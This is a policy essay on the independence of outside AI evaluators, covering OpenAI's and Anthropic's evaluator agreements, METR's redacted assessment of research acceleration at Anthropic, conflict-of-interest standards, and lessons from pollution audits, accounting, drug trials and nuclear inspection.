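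The rules on conversations are the most restrictive part of Apollo's agreement. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on the approved list approaches an Apollo evaluator, the evaluator must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. An employee worried about a product therefore can't raise the concern with Apollo confidentially. OpenAI had dismissed METR's main technical contact about six weeks before it announced these terms.

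Apollo also can't publish what it learns from a conversation unless it confirms the information independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor wasn't working for two weeks of a training run. Apollo could look for the gap in the logs. If it didn't have those logs, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's claim, and if OpenAI declined, Apollo could publish only the refusal and its effect on the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes, and a careful evaluator would want to check the claim anyway, but asking OpenAI for confirmation also tells the company which weakness the evaluator has noticed.

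OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking its safety claims. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling the White House pact, without mentioning Altman's promise. The programme may well fulfil the pact, because the pact committed companies only to working with independent outside evaluators.

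The new terms are better than some of the old ones. In June 2026 METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required the company's communications and legal team to approve METR's post (METR, 2026). Readers of that post could not know what OpenAI would have refused to approve. By contrast, Transluce has editorial control of its report and will give the complete version to the safety committee of OpenAI's board, so at least one group with authority over OpenAI will see whatever the public doesn't.

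Goodfire's role is different, and "independent assessor" is a doubtful description of it. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may make OpenAI's models safer, but in the usual classification of audits it is closer to a second-party review than a third-party one.

### METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic

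METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most detailed result of deep access so far, examines whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. If AI systems take over much of the work of building their successors, a company's abilities could grow faster than outsiders or its own safety staff can assess them.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, with effort equal to about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Brinsa (2026) adds in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR got more access than it expected, though Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR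 neither asked for nor received a chance to try unreleased models itself. The project began a month before the September promises, so it isn't a test of employee-like access.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though several calculations gave different results. The conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, where someone can state clearly what a good answer is and grade it.

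| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement of most of the team | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them |
| Main analysis of Anthropic's test scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores under other reasonable assumptions | Between 1.1 and 2.9 times |
| Analysis that included other companies' models | 1.4 times |

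The test scores come from Anthropic's version of an index by Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into a single number. METR compared how quickly that number rose before and after October 2025. If an index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, progress is 1.9 times as fast. But if the earlier period was unusually slow, and a normal year would have brought 13.5 points, 19 points is only 1.4 times the normal pace. Brinsa reports that Anthropic did have a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later speedup look larger than it is.

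METR offered two explanations for the lower figure that included other companies. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The confidence interval reflects the uncertainty in each model's score, but doesn't account for these two possibilities, the choice of models, or the assumptions about how hard the tests are.

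METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but stressed that this was a subjective estimate. It was more confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration, as Lorica (2026) also reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic's staff didn't agree on the figure. In informal Slack polls, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. An engineer who sets up an experiment in an afternoon instead of a week may still have to wait for the computers to run it.

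The shortest accounts left out most of this uncertainty. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That fairly summarises METR's best guess but omits the range and the restriction to well-specified tasks.

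#### The evidence readers can't see

Anthropic had a contractual right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk. It also had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

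A reader can therefore examine the argument from test scores but has to take much of the rest on trust. For example, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". It also warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so an equally competent evaluator might have read it differently.

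Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, gave the same reason and said that the details were commercially sensitive, but conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In its October announcement, Anthropic also said that malicious actors might use some of the information. It argued that evaluators could publish reasoned conclusions where the company couldn't publish the facts.

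These are good reasons for redacting, but they leave outsiders unable to judge the redactions. A training method that would help a rival is a trade secret, and anyone who thinks the race between laboratories is dangerous will also think it hazardous to publish the method, so a company that cared only about profit would remove the same paragraph as one that cared only about safety. Their decisions would differ mainly over facts that are embarrassing but useless to a competitor, such as how often a monitor fails.

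### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR could also compare what Anthropic wrote privately with what it published. Anthropic assesses the dangers of its own models in periodic Risk Reports. In the August 2026 edition, it wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) told investors that Anthropic believed the work was not yet moving twice as fast.

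The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though the company considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. From the numbers in that version, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 on one of the measures that Anthropic uses as an early signal. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

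The public statement was accurate, since the estimate was 1.97 and Anthropic had a reason to believe that the true figure was lower. But "not yet by a factor of 2" also describes a company whose research is 1.2 times as fast, so the statement left out the useful information, which was how close the estimate was to 2. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, which is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any estimate of this kind.

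The distinction matters because Anthropic has set itself an early warning threshold for this risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the assessment, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, made a stronger claim about the autumn. Mowshowitz quotes her as writing that a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in Anthropic's safety policy seemed to have been crossed already.

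METR's estimate of "about twice as fast" doesn't disprove the August statement. Anthropic was estimating how much AI assistance speeds up its research, while METR was comparing recent progress with earlier progress, whatever the cause. If AI caused 80% of an increase from 1 to 2, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8. METR was also describing October, when Anthropic had newer models.

### When METR disagreed in public

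METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's Risk Reports, although one might expect an evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill to keep its criticism private.

In the February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR (2026) wrote that the evidence was not enough to establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR criticised the survey's small sample and wording. It accepted Anthropic's conclusion only because of evidence that had appeared since, including its own tests of the model, and would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone.

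METR published its original review alongside an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and advised readers to start with the original. An evaluator could easily have sent its criticisms to the company, waited for the corrections and published only a favourable review. The final documents would have been accurate, but nobody would have known that the company's first attempt had failed.

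In its November review of the August report, METR again accepted that the risk was low but publicly raised the possibility that the models had passed Anthropic's own warning threshold. Anthropic had shared a private version of the report and could redact non-public information, but METR says its review describes every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. These descriptions don't reveal the evidence, but they make it harder for a company to hide a disagreement by removing the facts behind it.

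These reviews are strong evidence that METR can criticise Anthropic's reasoning in public. They are weaker evidence that it could tell the public Anthropic's models were too dangerous to use, with a product launch at stake and most of the reasons redacted. METR has not yet had to do that, because in each review it agreed that the overall risk was low.

### The evaluators' own standard

The evaluators have tried to set common terms so that none has to negotiate alone. Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of 12 research organisations. The Forum's first standard, AEF-1, which Transluce's *Governance* dates to December 2025, sets minimum conditions for independent outside evaluations and includes a checklist that evaluators can fill in and publish with their results. METR used it for a report in May 2026, and Transluce will use it to document its conditions at OpenAI.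 OpenAI's remark that there are no standards is therefore only partly right, although AEF-1 predates the embedded programmes.

On 18 September 2026, days after the companies made their promises, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, which sets five conditions. More than 200 people have signed it.

1. Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. AI companies don't own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and don't make any payment depend on the findings.
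2. Each company admits several evaluators with different expertise and lets them publish their disagreements.
3. Evaluators can describe their methods, findings and terms, and can speak to the company's board without a filter. Redaction is limited in time and protects only critical interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
4. Companies don't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators have funding that would survive a dispute.
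5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

Anthropic comes fairly close to meeting the fifth condition, but OpenAI doesn't, because of its approved list and the lack of access to Slack. OpenAI does better on part of the third, since Transluce can go directly to the board's safety committee. Both companies' redaction rights look broader than the letter would allow. Anthropic could redact "any non-public information" in METR's assessment, which covers nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns. Anthropic gave a narrower reason for its redactions, but the agreement didn't require one.

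The first condition may be awkward for Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic has also taken on as an evaluator. Large consultancies often help clients adopt AI products, so Accenture would have to show that it has no other significant business with Anthropic.

Evaluators wrote the rules on their own independence in both the letter and AEF-1, which is an obvious weakness because they could be too easy on themselves. A long checklist might also favour established evaluators over newcomers.

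### Are AEF-1's conflict rules too loose?

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that the Forum has been far too easy on itself. He says that the 19 pages of AEF-1 ignore the existing literature on conflicts of interest and leave large loopholes, and he compares them with the policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which takes about a page. His objections vary in strength.

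The most convincing criticism of AEF-1 concerns recent employment. AEF-1 has evaluators state whether any staff on the project "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". An evaluator can truthfully answer no about someone who left OpenAI last month. The scientific journal PNAS treats any competing interest from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman gives the example of a former OpenAI employee who joined METR and contributed to a report that covered OpenAI. The report's checklist didn't mention the person's recent job.

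Section 2.4 of AEF-1 also has a general requirement that evaluators clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest, which a strict reader would apply to a job that ended recently. But people filling in a checklist tend to answer only what it specifically asks. OpenAI's protocols for its embedded assessors have a section on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, so the company evidently considers recent jobs relevant. Extending AEF-1's question to cover the previous two or four years would take little effort. The change would affect many evaluators, because few people outside the laboratories know how to evaluate advanced models.

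The checklist's question about simultaneous employment also misses prospective jobs. One of METR's evaluators on the assessment of research speed was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the recorded answer was still "no". An evaluator who hopes to join a company has a strong reason not to annoy it. METR did disclose the talks, however, and Bak-Coleman's source for them is METR's own list of disclosures in the assessment.

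METR's conflict-of-interest policy is stricter than the checklist. Under its test, staff write down the full details of a possible conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would trust the assessment materially less (quoted in Bak-Coleman 2026, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*). Talks about a job with the auditee would surely reduce many people's trust. Disclosing them lets readers discount the result but doesn't remove the incentive to favor the auditee. A stricter rule would take the person off the project. A team of two and a half people might then lose much of its expertise. The report did have several contributors, but only part of the Anthropic data was open to all of them. As a compromise, the American Heart Association lets a medical panel member with a relevant tie join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations the tie affects.

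A third objection is that AEF-1 does not bar a company's competitors from controlling its evaluator. Section 2.2 requires only that the company under assessment did not exercise "organizational or financial control over the evaluator", although section 2.4 requires the disclosure of any equity stake a competitor holds in the evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. Bak-Coleman accepts that no public evidence shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

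A competitor's stake would be more likely to make an evaluator too harsh than too lenient, which is still a distortion. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned this down, according to Mowshowitz. Goodfire has therefore had both an investor with a reason to welcome bad news about OpenAI and a possible buyer with the opposite interest. The September letter is stricter than AEF-1 on this point because it excludes evaluators owned or governed by any frontier AI company, including the auditee's rivals. A small investment might not count as ownership, though, and the letter doesn't define the limit.

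*Donors' holdings* are harder to deal with. Evaluators that refuse the laboratories' money need other funding, and much of it comes from charities whose founders have invested in AI companies. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 lets donors keep undisclosed stakes. Suppose a donor owns $1 billion of shares in a laboratory and gives an evaluator $10 million a year. A report that cut the laboratory's value by 2% would cost the donor $20 million, twice the annual grant. The evaluator's director would know this even if the donor never mentioned it.

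It is less clear which reports would hurt such a donor. Bak-Coleman describes METR's work on research speed as an assessment of Anthropic before its stock market listing. METR's finding was a safety warning, but investors might be glad to hear that a company is improving its products twice as fast. Bak-Coleman also expects the reply that some donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and so wouldn't profit personally. He answers that the structure matters more than individual motives, because the public has to be able to trust it. That is a good argument for publishing the holdings, but he offers no evidence that any donor has influenced a result.

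The last objection is *dependence on future access*, which Bak-Coleman says AEF-1 cannot address. The simple model of when leniency benefits an evaluator applies here too, because an evaluator that takes no fee can still lose the access it needs to do the work its donors fund. Free use of models also saves it money, and METR states that AI companies have given it access and tokens (the units in which they measure use of a model) for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations.

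Transluce's agreement shows how the pressure could work. Its six-week pilot at OpenAI starts in early December, and the two organisations intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027, on terms they haven't settled. Transluce may therefore be writing its first report while negotiating the access it needs for the second. During the pilot, OpenAI also decides whether to grant each further request.

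The letter's ban on retaliation wouldn't help much, because a company can give other reasons for not renewing an agreement. But the record so far is better than this argument suggests. METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May, and Anthropic gave it much deeper access from August. METR also published an unflattering account of the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November. Public pressure after that incident made it harder to exclude METR, so a year with less public pressure would be a better test.

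### The charge that evaluators belong to one movement

In his first article, Bak-Coleman makes a broader accusation, as much about politics as about money. He argues that all but a few of the Forum's members belong to a network that grew with funding from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. The movement's donors have paid for much of the work on whether AI could cause a global catastrophe. Staff move between the AI companies, the movement's charities and the evaluators. Page Hedley, who runs the Forum member Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and worked for one of these charities. A METR board member was previously a founding adviser to Transluce.

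Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if oil companies' investors funded a charity that funded the inspectors of oil companies. The comparison fairly describes the funding, but a charity funded by oil investors would presumably play down the dangers of oil, whereas critics of effective altruism usually complain that it exaggerates the dangers of AI. Bak-Coleman himself refers to "crank claims" that AI is about to destroy humanity. Evaluators might be too lenient because their donors own shares in AI companies, or too alarmed because of the movement's beliefs. Evidence for one bias counts against the other, and a critic who alleges both can explain any result.

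According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic, so its assessment did not simply confirm what the team already believed. This is a little evidence against prejudice, but outsiders cannot check whether the redacted evidence justified the change of mind.

A shared outlook is more likely to affect which questions evaluators ask than how they answer them. All four of OpenAI's embedded assessments concern the alignment and monitoring of its models, mostly during training and internal use. None of the announced plans includes a check on whether ChatGPT treats women and men alike, or how it affects teenagers who talk to it every night. The evaluators aren't solely responsible for this scope, since OpenAI had to agree to it. Transluce also studies child safety in other projects. The letter's signatories also include Joy Buolamwini and Rumman Chowdhury,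 who are known for examining bias, and its second condition is that evaluators come from a range of fields. But so far the laboratories have given most of this access to people who worry about losing control of AI.

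## Which safeguards worked when other fields had the same problem?

Pollution auditors, accountants, credit rating agencies, drug researchers and nuclear inspectors have all had to judge companies that could pay, befriend or mislead them. The safeguards in these fields have a much longer track record than any in AI, and economists tested one set in a randomised experiment.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

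In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat introduced yearly environmental audits for highly polluting plants. Each plant hired and paid its own audit firm. The firm visited three times a year, measured pollutants in air and water, and reported to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certificates every two years. They could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for a false report.

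The prices suggest that many auditors weren't doing proper audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. The regulator thought the reports were useless and barely reviewed them. Industry then tried to have the audits abolished in court on the grounds that the regulator didn't follow them up, but lost.

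Working with the regulator, the economists randomly chose about half of the 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, for a new audit system in 2009 and 2010. The other plants continued to hire their own auditors. The new system made four changes.

1. *Random assignment.* The researchers chose each plant's auditor by lot, and the plant had to accept the choice.
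2. *Payment from a central pool.* Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from funds raised for the study, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
3. *Back-checks.* Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. They measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same methods.
4. *Pay for accuracy.* In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average fee stayed the same.

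Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke. The back-checks showed that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would pass without raising suspicion. The back-checks did not show the same cluster, as they would have if the plants had really been running their equipment just well enough to pass.

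| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings in the same range, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. So the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

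About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the others. J-PAL, the research network to which the economists belong, puts the reduction at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The size of the difference depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the difference shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

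The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the plants that cleaned up were mostly the worst polluters. Those plants were the most likely to be punished if their pollution was reported accurately. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% where it exceeded the limit tenfold.

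The economists tested the four changes as a package, so their separate effects are mostly unknown. They doubted that some of the changes would work alone. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still accept a bribe. A reputation for leniency would still attract clients if auditors were not assigned at random. In the simple model of when leniency pays, the package both reduced the gain from leniency and raised the risk. There is some separate evidence for the bonuses, since the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began. But every auditor in the new system became eligible at once, so something else that changed that year could explain the rise.

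Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. They warn that two years may be too short to reveal some problems, such as back-checkers who start colluding with auditors.

#### After the experiment

Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now picks each plant's auditor without input from auditors or the regulator's staff, and the plant pays a fixed price.

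The scheme still had serious weaknesses several years later. India's Comptroller and Auditor General, who audits government bodies, examined audit reports on 26 large plants from 2017 to 2019 in *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 report on air pollution. Only six of the 26 reports calculated a plant's total emissions, and five of those got it wrong. Some readings didn't match the regulator's own inspections or the plants' continuous monitors, and the reports weren't public. The state government replied that legal limits apply to concentrations rather than totals, but that it had told auditors to calculate the totals and would consider publishing the reports.

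The Comptroller's staff didn't repeat the back-checks, so their review can't show whether auditors had resumed false reporting. Readings from different days can also differ without any false reporting. The clearer problem was staffing at the regulator, where the state had abolished 223 of 728 posts in 2018 although the number of permits had more than tripled since 2008. Random assignment can keep a plant from choosing a lenient auditor, but it doesn't give the regulator's staff time to read the audit reports.

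India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules that require random assignment and forbid auditors to have family or financial ties to a plant. But the rules also let a project's owner assign an audit, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment, and they leave fees to later guidelines. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules don't address conflicts of interest from how auditors are paid. It also reports that almost half the posts at state pollution boards were vacant.

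#### What the experiment needed

Back-checks work when two competent teams can expect similar readings, as they can when sampling the same chimney with the same equipment. The law also sets a maximum for that reading. But two teams investigating whether an AI model would deceive its developers may choose different tests and honestly reach different answers, so a regulator couldn't treat a mismatch as evidence of a false report.

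Bias audits of hiring tools are a better match because anyone with the applicants' records can recalculate an impact ratio. New York City, however, has no right to demand those records from an employer.

Gujarat also had more willing auditors than the experiment needed, and a regulator that imposed serious penalties. In the year before the study, about 10% of the plants had their electricity or water cut off at least once as punishment. By contrast, few organisations can evaluate an advanced AI model, and the company that makes it can still refuse them access.

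### Accountants and credit rating agencies

The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had been earning about as much from consulting for Enron as from auditing it. In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which banned accounting firms from selling many kinds of consulting, such as designing financial systems, to the companies they audit. The ban gave auditors less reason to keep quiet about a client's problems, because they had less income to lose if the client dropped them.

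The Act also ended more than 50 years in which American auditors largely regulated themselves, with accounting firms reviewing one another's work. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit with legal powers to decide who may audit listed companies, inspect the auditors' work and fine them. The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and the others every three years.

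Inspectors seem to have been better than fellow accountants at telling good auditors from bad ones. *PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality* compared both kinds of review with several signs of a poor audit, including whether the client later had to correct its accounts. It found that the PCAOB's inspection reports distinguished stronger auditors from weaker ones, but found no evidence that the earlier peer reviews did. This is a reason for caution about proposals to have AI companies test one another's models.

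It is harder to show that inspections improved audits. *The effect of PCAOB inspections on Big 4 audit quality* (Carcello, Hollingsworth and Mastrolia, 2011) found that after each of the first two inspections, the accounts of the four largest accounting firms' clients contained fewer unusual adjustments of the kind that companies use to make their profits look better. *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* found that share prices reacted more strongly to surprising profits once inspections had begun, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. But *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* describes earlier research as finding generally little evidence that inspections improve American audits, and says that the profession is harshly critical of the inspections.

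Part of the difficulty is that Congress changed many rules within a short time, without a randomly chosen comparison group like the one in the Gujarat experiment. The board inspects some firms more often than others, which allows another comparison. *The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection* looked at small and midsize accounting firms and found that clients of firms inspected yearly may get better audits, but may also pay significantly more. Firms inspected yearly have more clients, though, so they may differ in other ways.

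The reform had limits. Companies still pay their auditors, and Congress didn't require them to change firms regularly, although three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission had testified in favour of this, according to Duflo and colleagues. The board must also keep its criticisms of a firm's quality controls confidential if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months, which encourages firms to fix them but leaves investors uninformed in the meantime. Inspectors also need access to audit firms, and from 2007 Chinese authorities impeded inspections in China and Hong Kong, according to the SEC Historical Society.

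AI has no body with comparable powers to reopen an auditor's files, and few agreed standards for judging what is in them. Researchers studying failed AI audits also have few signs of failure as visible as corrected financial accounts.

Credit rating agencies kept the payment system that Gujarat replaced. They estimate how likely a borrower is to repay, and the company or bank that issues a bond usually pays for its rating. Sarbanes-Oxley only required a report to Congress on them. In 2008 the agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to take payment up front, which made it harder for an issuer to hold back the fee until it saw a rating it liked. Later legislation restricted the other services they can sell. The issuer still chooses the agency, so an agency that gives strict ratings can lose the next contract.

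Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that suggest this affects ratings. One examined a single agency's ratings of complex bundles of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team that handled new business, and the gap between them predicted later downgrades. The other compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Studies like these need two opinions on the same borrower and, preferably, a later event that shows which was right. Outsiders seldom have even two full evaluations of the same AI system by evaluators with different sources of income.

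### Drug trials and public registers

Researchers have measured the effect of company funding more thoroughly in medicine than in any other field. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical research organisation Cochrane, compared drug and medical device studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies that had other sponsors. It covered 75 papers, according to Global Family Doctor's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes*. The manufacturer-sponsored studies more often reported that the product worked and drew favourable conclusions.

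An earlier edition of the review, covering 48 papers, found a ratio of 1.24 for favourable results and 1.31 for favourable conclusions. So if 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 62 of every 100 sponsored studies would. This difference could be partly innocent, since a company may pay for large trials only of drugs that already look promising. It is harder to excuse the 2017 edition's finding that conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies than in independent ones, with a ratio of 0.83. If conclusions matched results in 90 of 100 independent studies, they would match in about 75 of 100 sponsored ones. But that estimate is based on just six papers, and the evidence on whether sponsored studies report larger benefits was too varied to combine.

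Lundh and colleagues concluded that the usual checks on a study's methods can't explain the bias. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial* (2017) explains that a sponsor can influence the result through the choice of question, the design, the analysis, selective reporting or the wording of the conclusions. Lisa Bero, one of the reviewers, told Medical Xpress that no standard tool for assessing bias counted industry sponsorship as a risk. A reader who checks only the methods of an AI evaluation could also miss a sponsor's influence.

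Public registers address selective reporting. Since 2005, leading medical journals have generally refused to publish a trial unless the researchers entered its plan in a public register before enrolling patients. Outsiders can notice when a trial's results never appear, or when the published paper emphasises a different outcome than planned. The Cochrane findings don't show that registration failed, because many of the studies in the review predate this requirement.

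Registration spread because researchers needed to publish in journals, and the journals could reject unregistered studies. AI companies can publish evaluations on their own websites, where nobody can reject a result because the test wasn't registered.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

In *The Limits of Transparency*, Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe that nearly all policies on conflicts of interest include disclosure. Disclosure is inexpensive and lets everyone keep their existing arrangements. The assumption is that people who know about a conflict will discount the advice by about the right amount.

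*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) used jars of coins to test whether disclosing a conflict of interest protects people from biased advice. One person saw a jar briefly from a distance and guessed how much money it held. An adviser who had seen the jar up close suggested an amount, and some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. These advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose their incentive. The people they advised became more sceptical, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration.

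Suppose a jar contains $20. Without disclosure, an adviser suggests $24, and the listener takes off $2 and guesses $22. With disclosure, the adviser suggests $28. The listener is more suspicious and takes off $4, but the resulting guess of $24 is less accurate.

*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) later examined two reasons for the exaggeration. Advisers may inflate their advice because they expect listeners to discount it, and they may feel it is fair to mislead someone they have warned. *The burden of disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found in six experiments that disclosure could also reduce people's trust in advice yet make them feel more obliged to follow it, because they now knew that the adviser would benefit.

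These results have limits because advisers in a laboratory may never meet their listeners again, while professionals have reputations to protect. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, added reputations to a coin-jar experiment and concluded that compulsory disclosure can still make the problem worse, but may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that experimental results are mixed, with some suggesting that feedback, penalties and professional norms can reduce the harm. They doubt the more favourable experiments because they think these made it unrealistically obvious that the adviser was lying. Cain co-wrote the original study, so he has a stake in this argument.

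Disclosure may do more good where advisers can avoid conflicts of interest, because reporting no conflicts is then an advantage. Few AI evaluators can avoid such conflicts while they depend on the companies for access.

Readers of AI evaluations also lack the feedback that would teach them how much to discount a result for a conflict of interest. Someone who knows about the METR evaluator's job talks with Anthropic still can't tell whether to adjust the estimate of research speed by 1%, 20% or nothing, and nobody can later check the estimate against the true figure. Disclosure is still better than secrecy, because critics rely on it to find conflicts.

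### Inspectors who work at the reactor

Nuclear power offers the closest precedent for evaluators who work inside a company. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US nuclear safety agency, bases its own employees at power plants as resident inspectors. *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*, by the campaign group the Union of Concerned Scientists, traces the practice to a trial in 1974. Twenty inspectors were based at plants in 1978. The programme grew quickly after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and by 1981 every operating plant had a resident inspector. The NRC generally assigns two inspectors to a site with one or two reactors and three to a site with three.

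Federal rules entitle Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors to immediate access to a nuclear plant, equivalent to that of its regular employees. This is close to what Sam Altman promised outside evaluators at OpenAI. But a plant doesn't choose its inspectors, negotiate the terms of their access or decide whether they can come back next year. The nuclear industry pays much of the cost through fees to the commission, so inspectors get their money from an agency that the plant can't dismiss.

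An inspector who works at the same nuclear plant for years may come to sympathise with the people there, especially in a small town. According to the NRC (2022), inspectors can stay at one plant for no more than seven years and must tell their managers about any earlier relationships with its staff or contractors. The agency also discourages them from attending social events with plant employees. NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Reactor Facilities* (2005) requires managers to monitor inspectors' objectivity.

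The drawback of rotation is that departing inspectors take years of knowledge about the plant with them. When the limit was five years, the NRC (1997) reported that its resident inspectors had become less experienced on average. More had left the programme in each of the previous four years, and the NRC couldn't train qualified replacements fast enough. The later seven-year limit lets inspectors stay two years longer at a plant they know.

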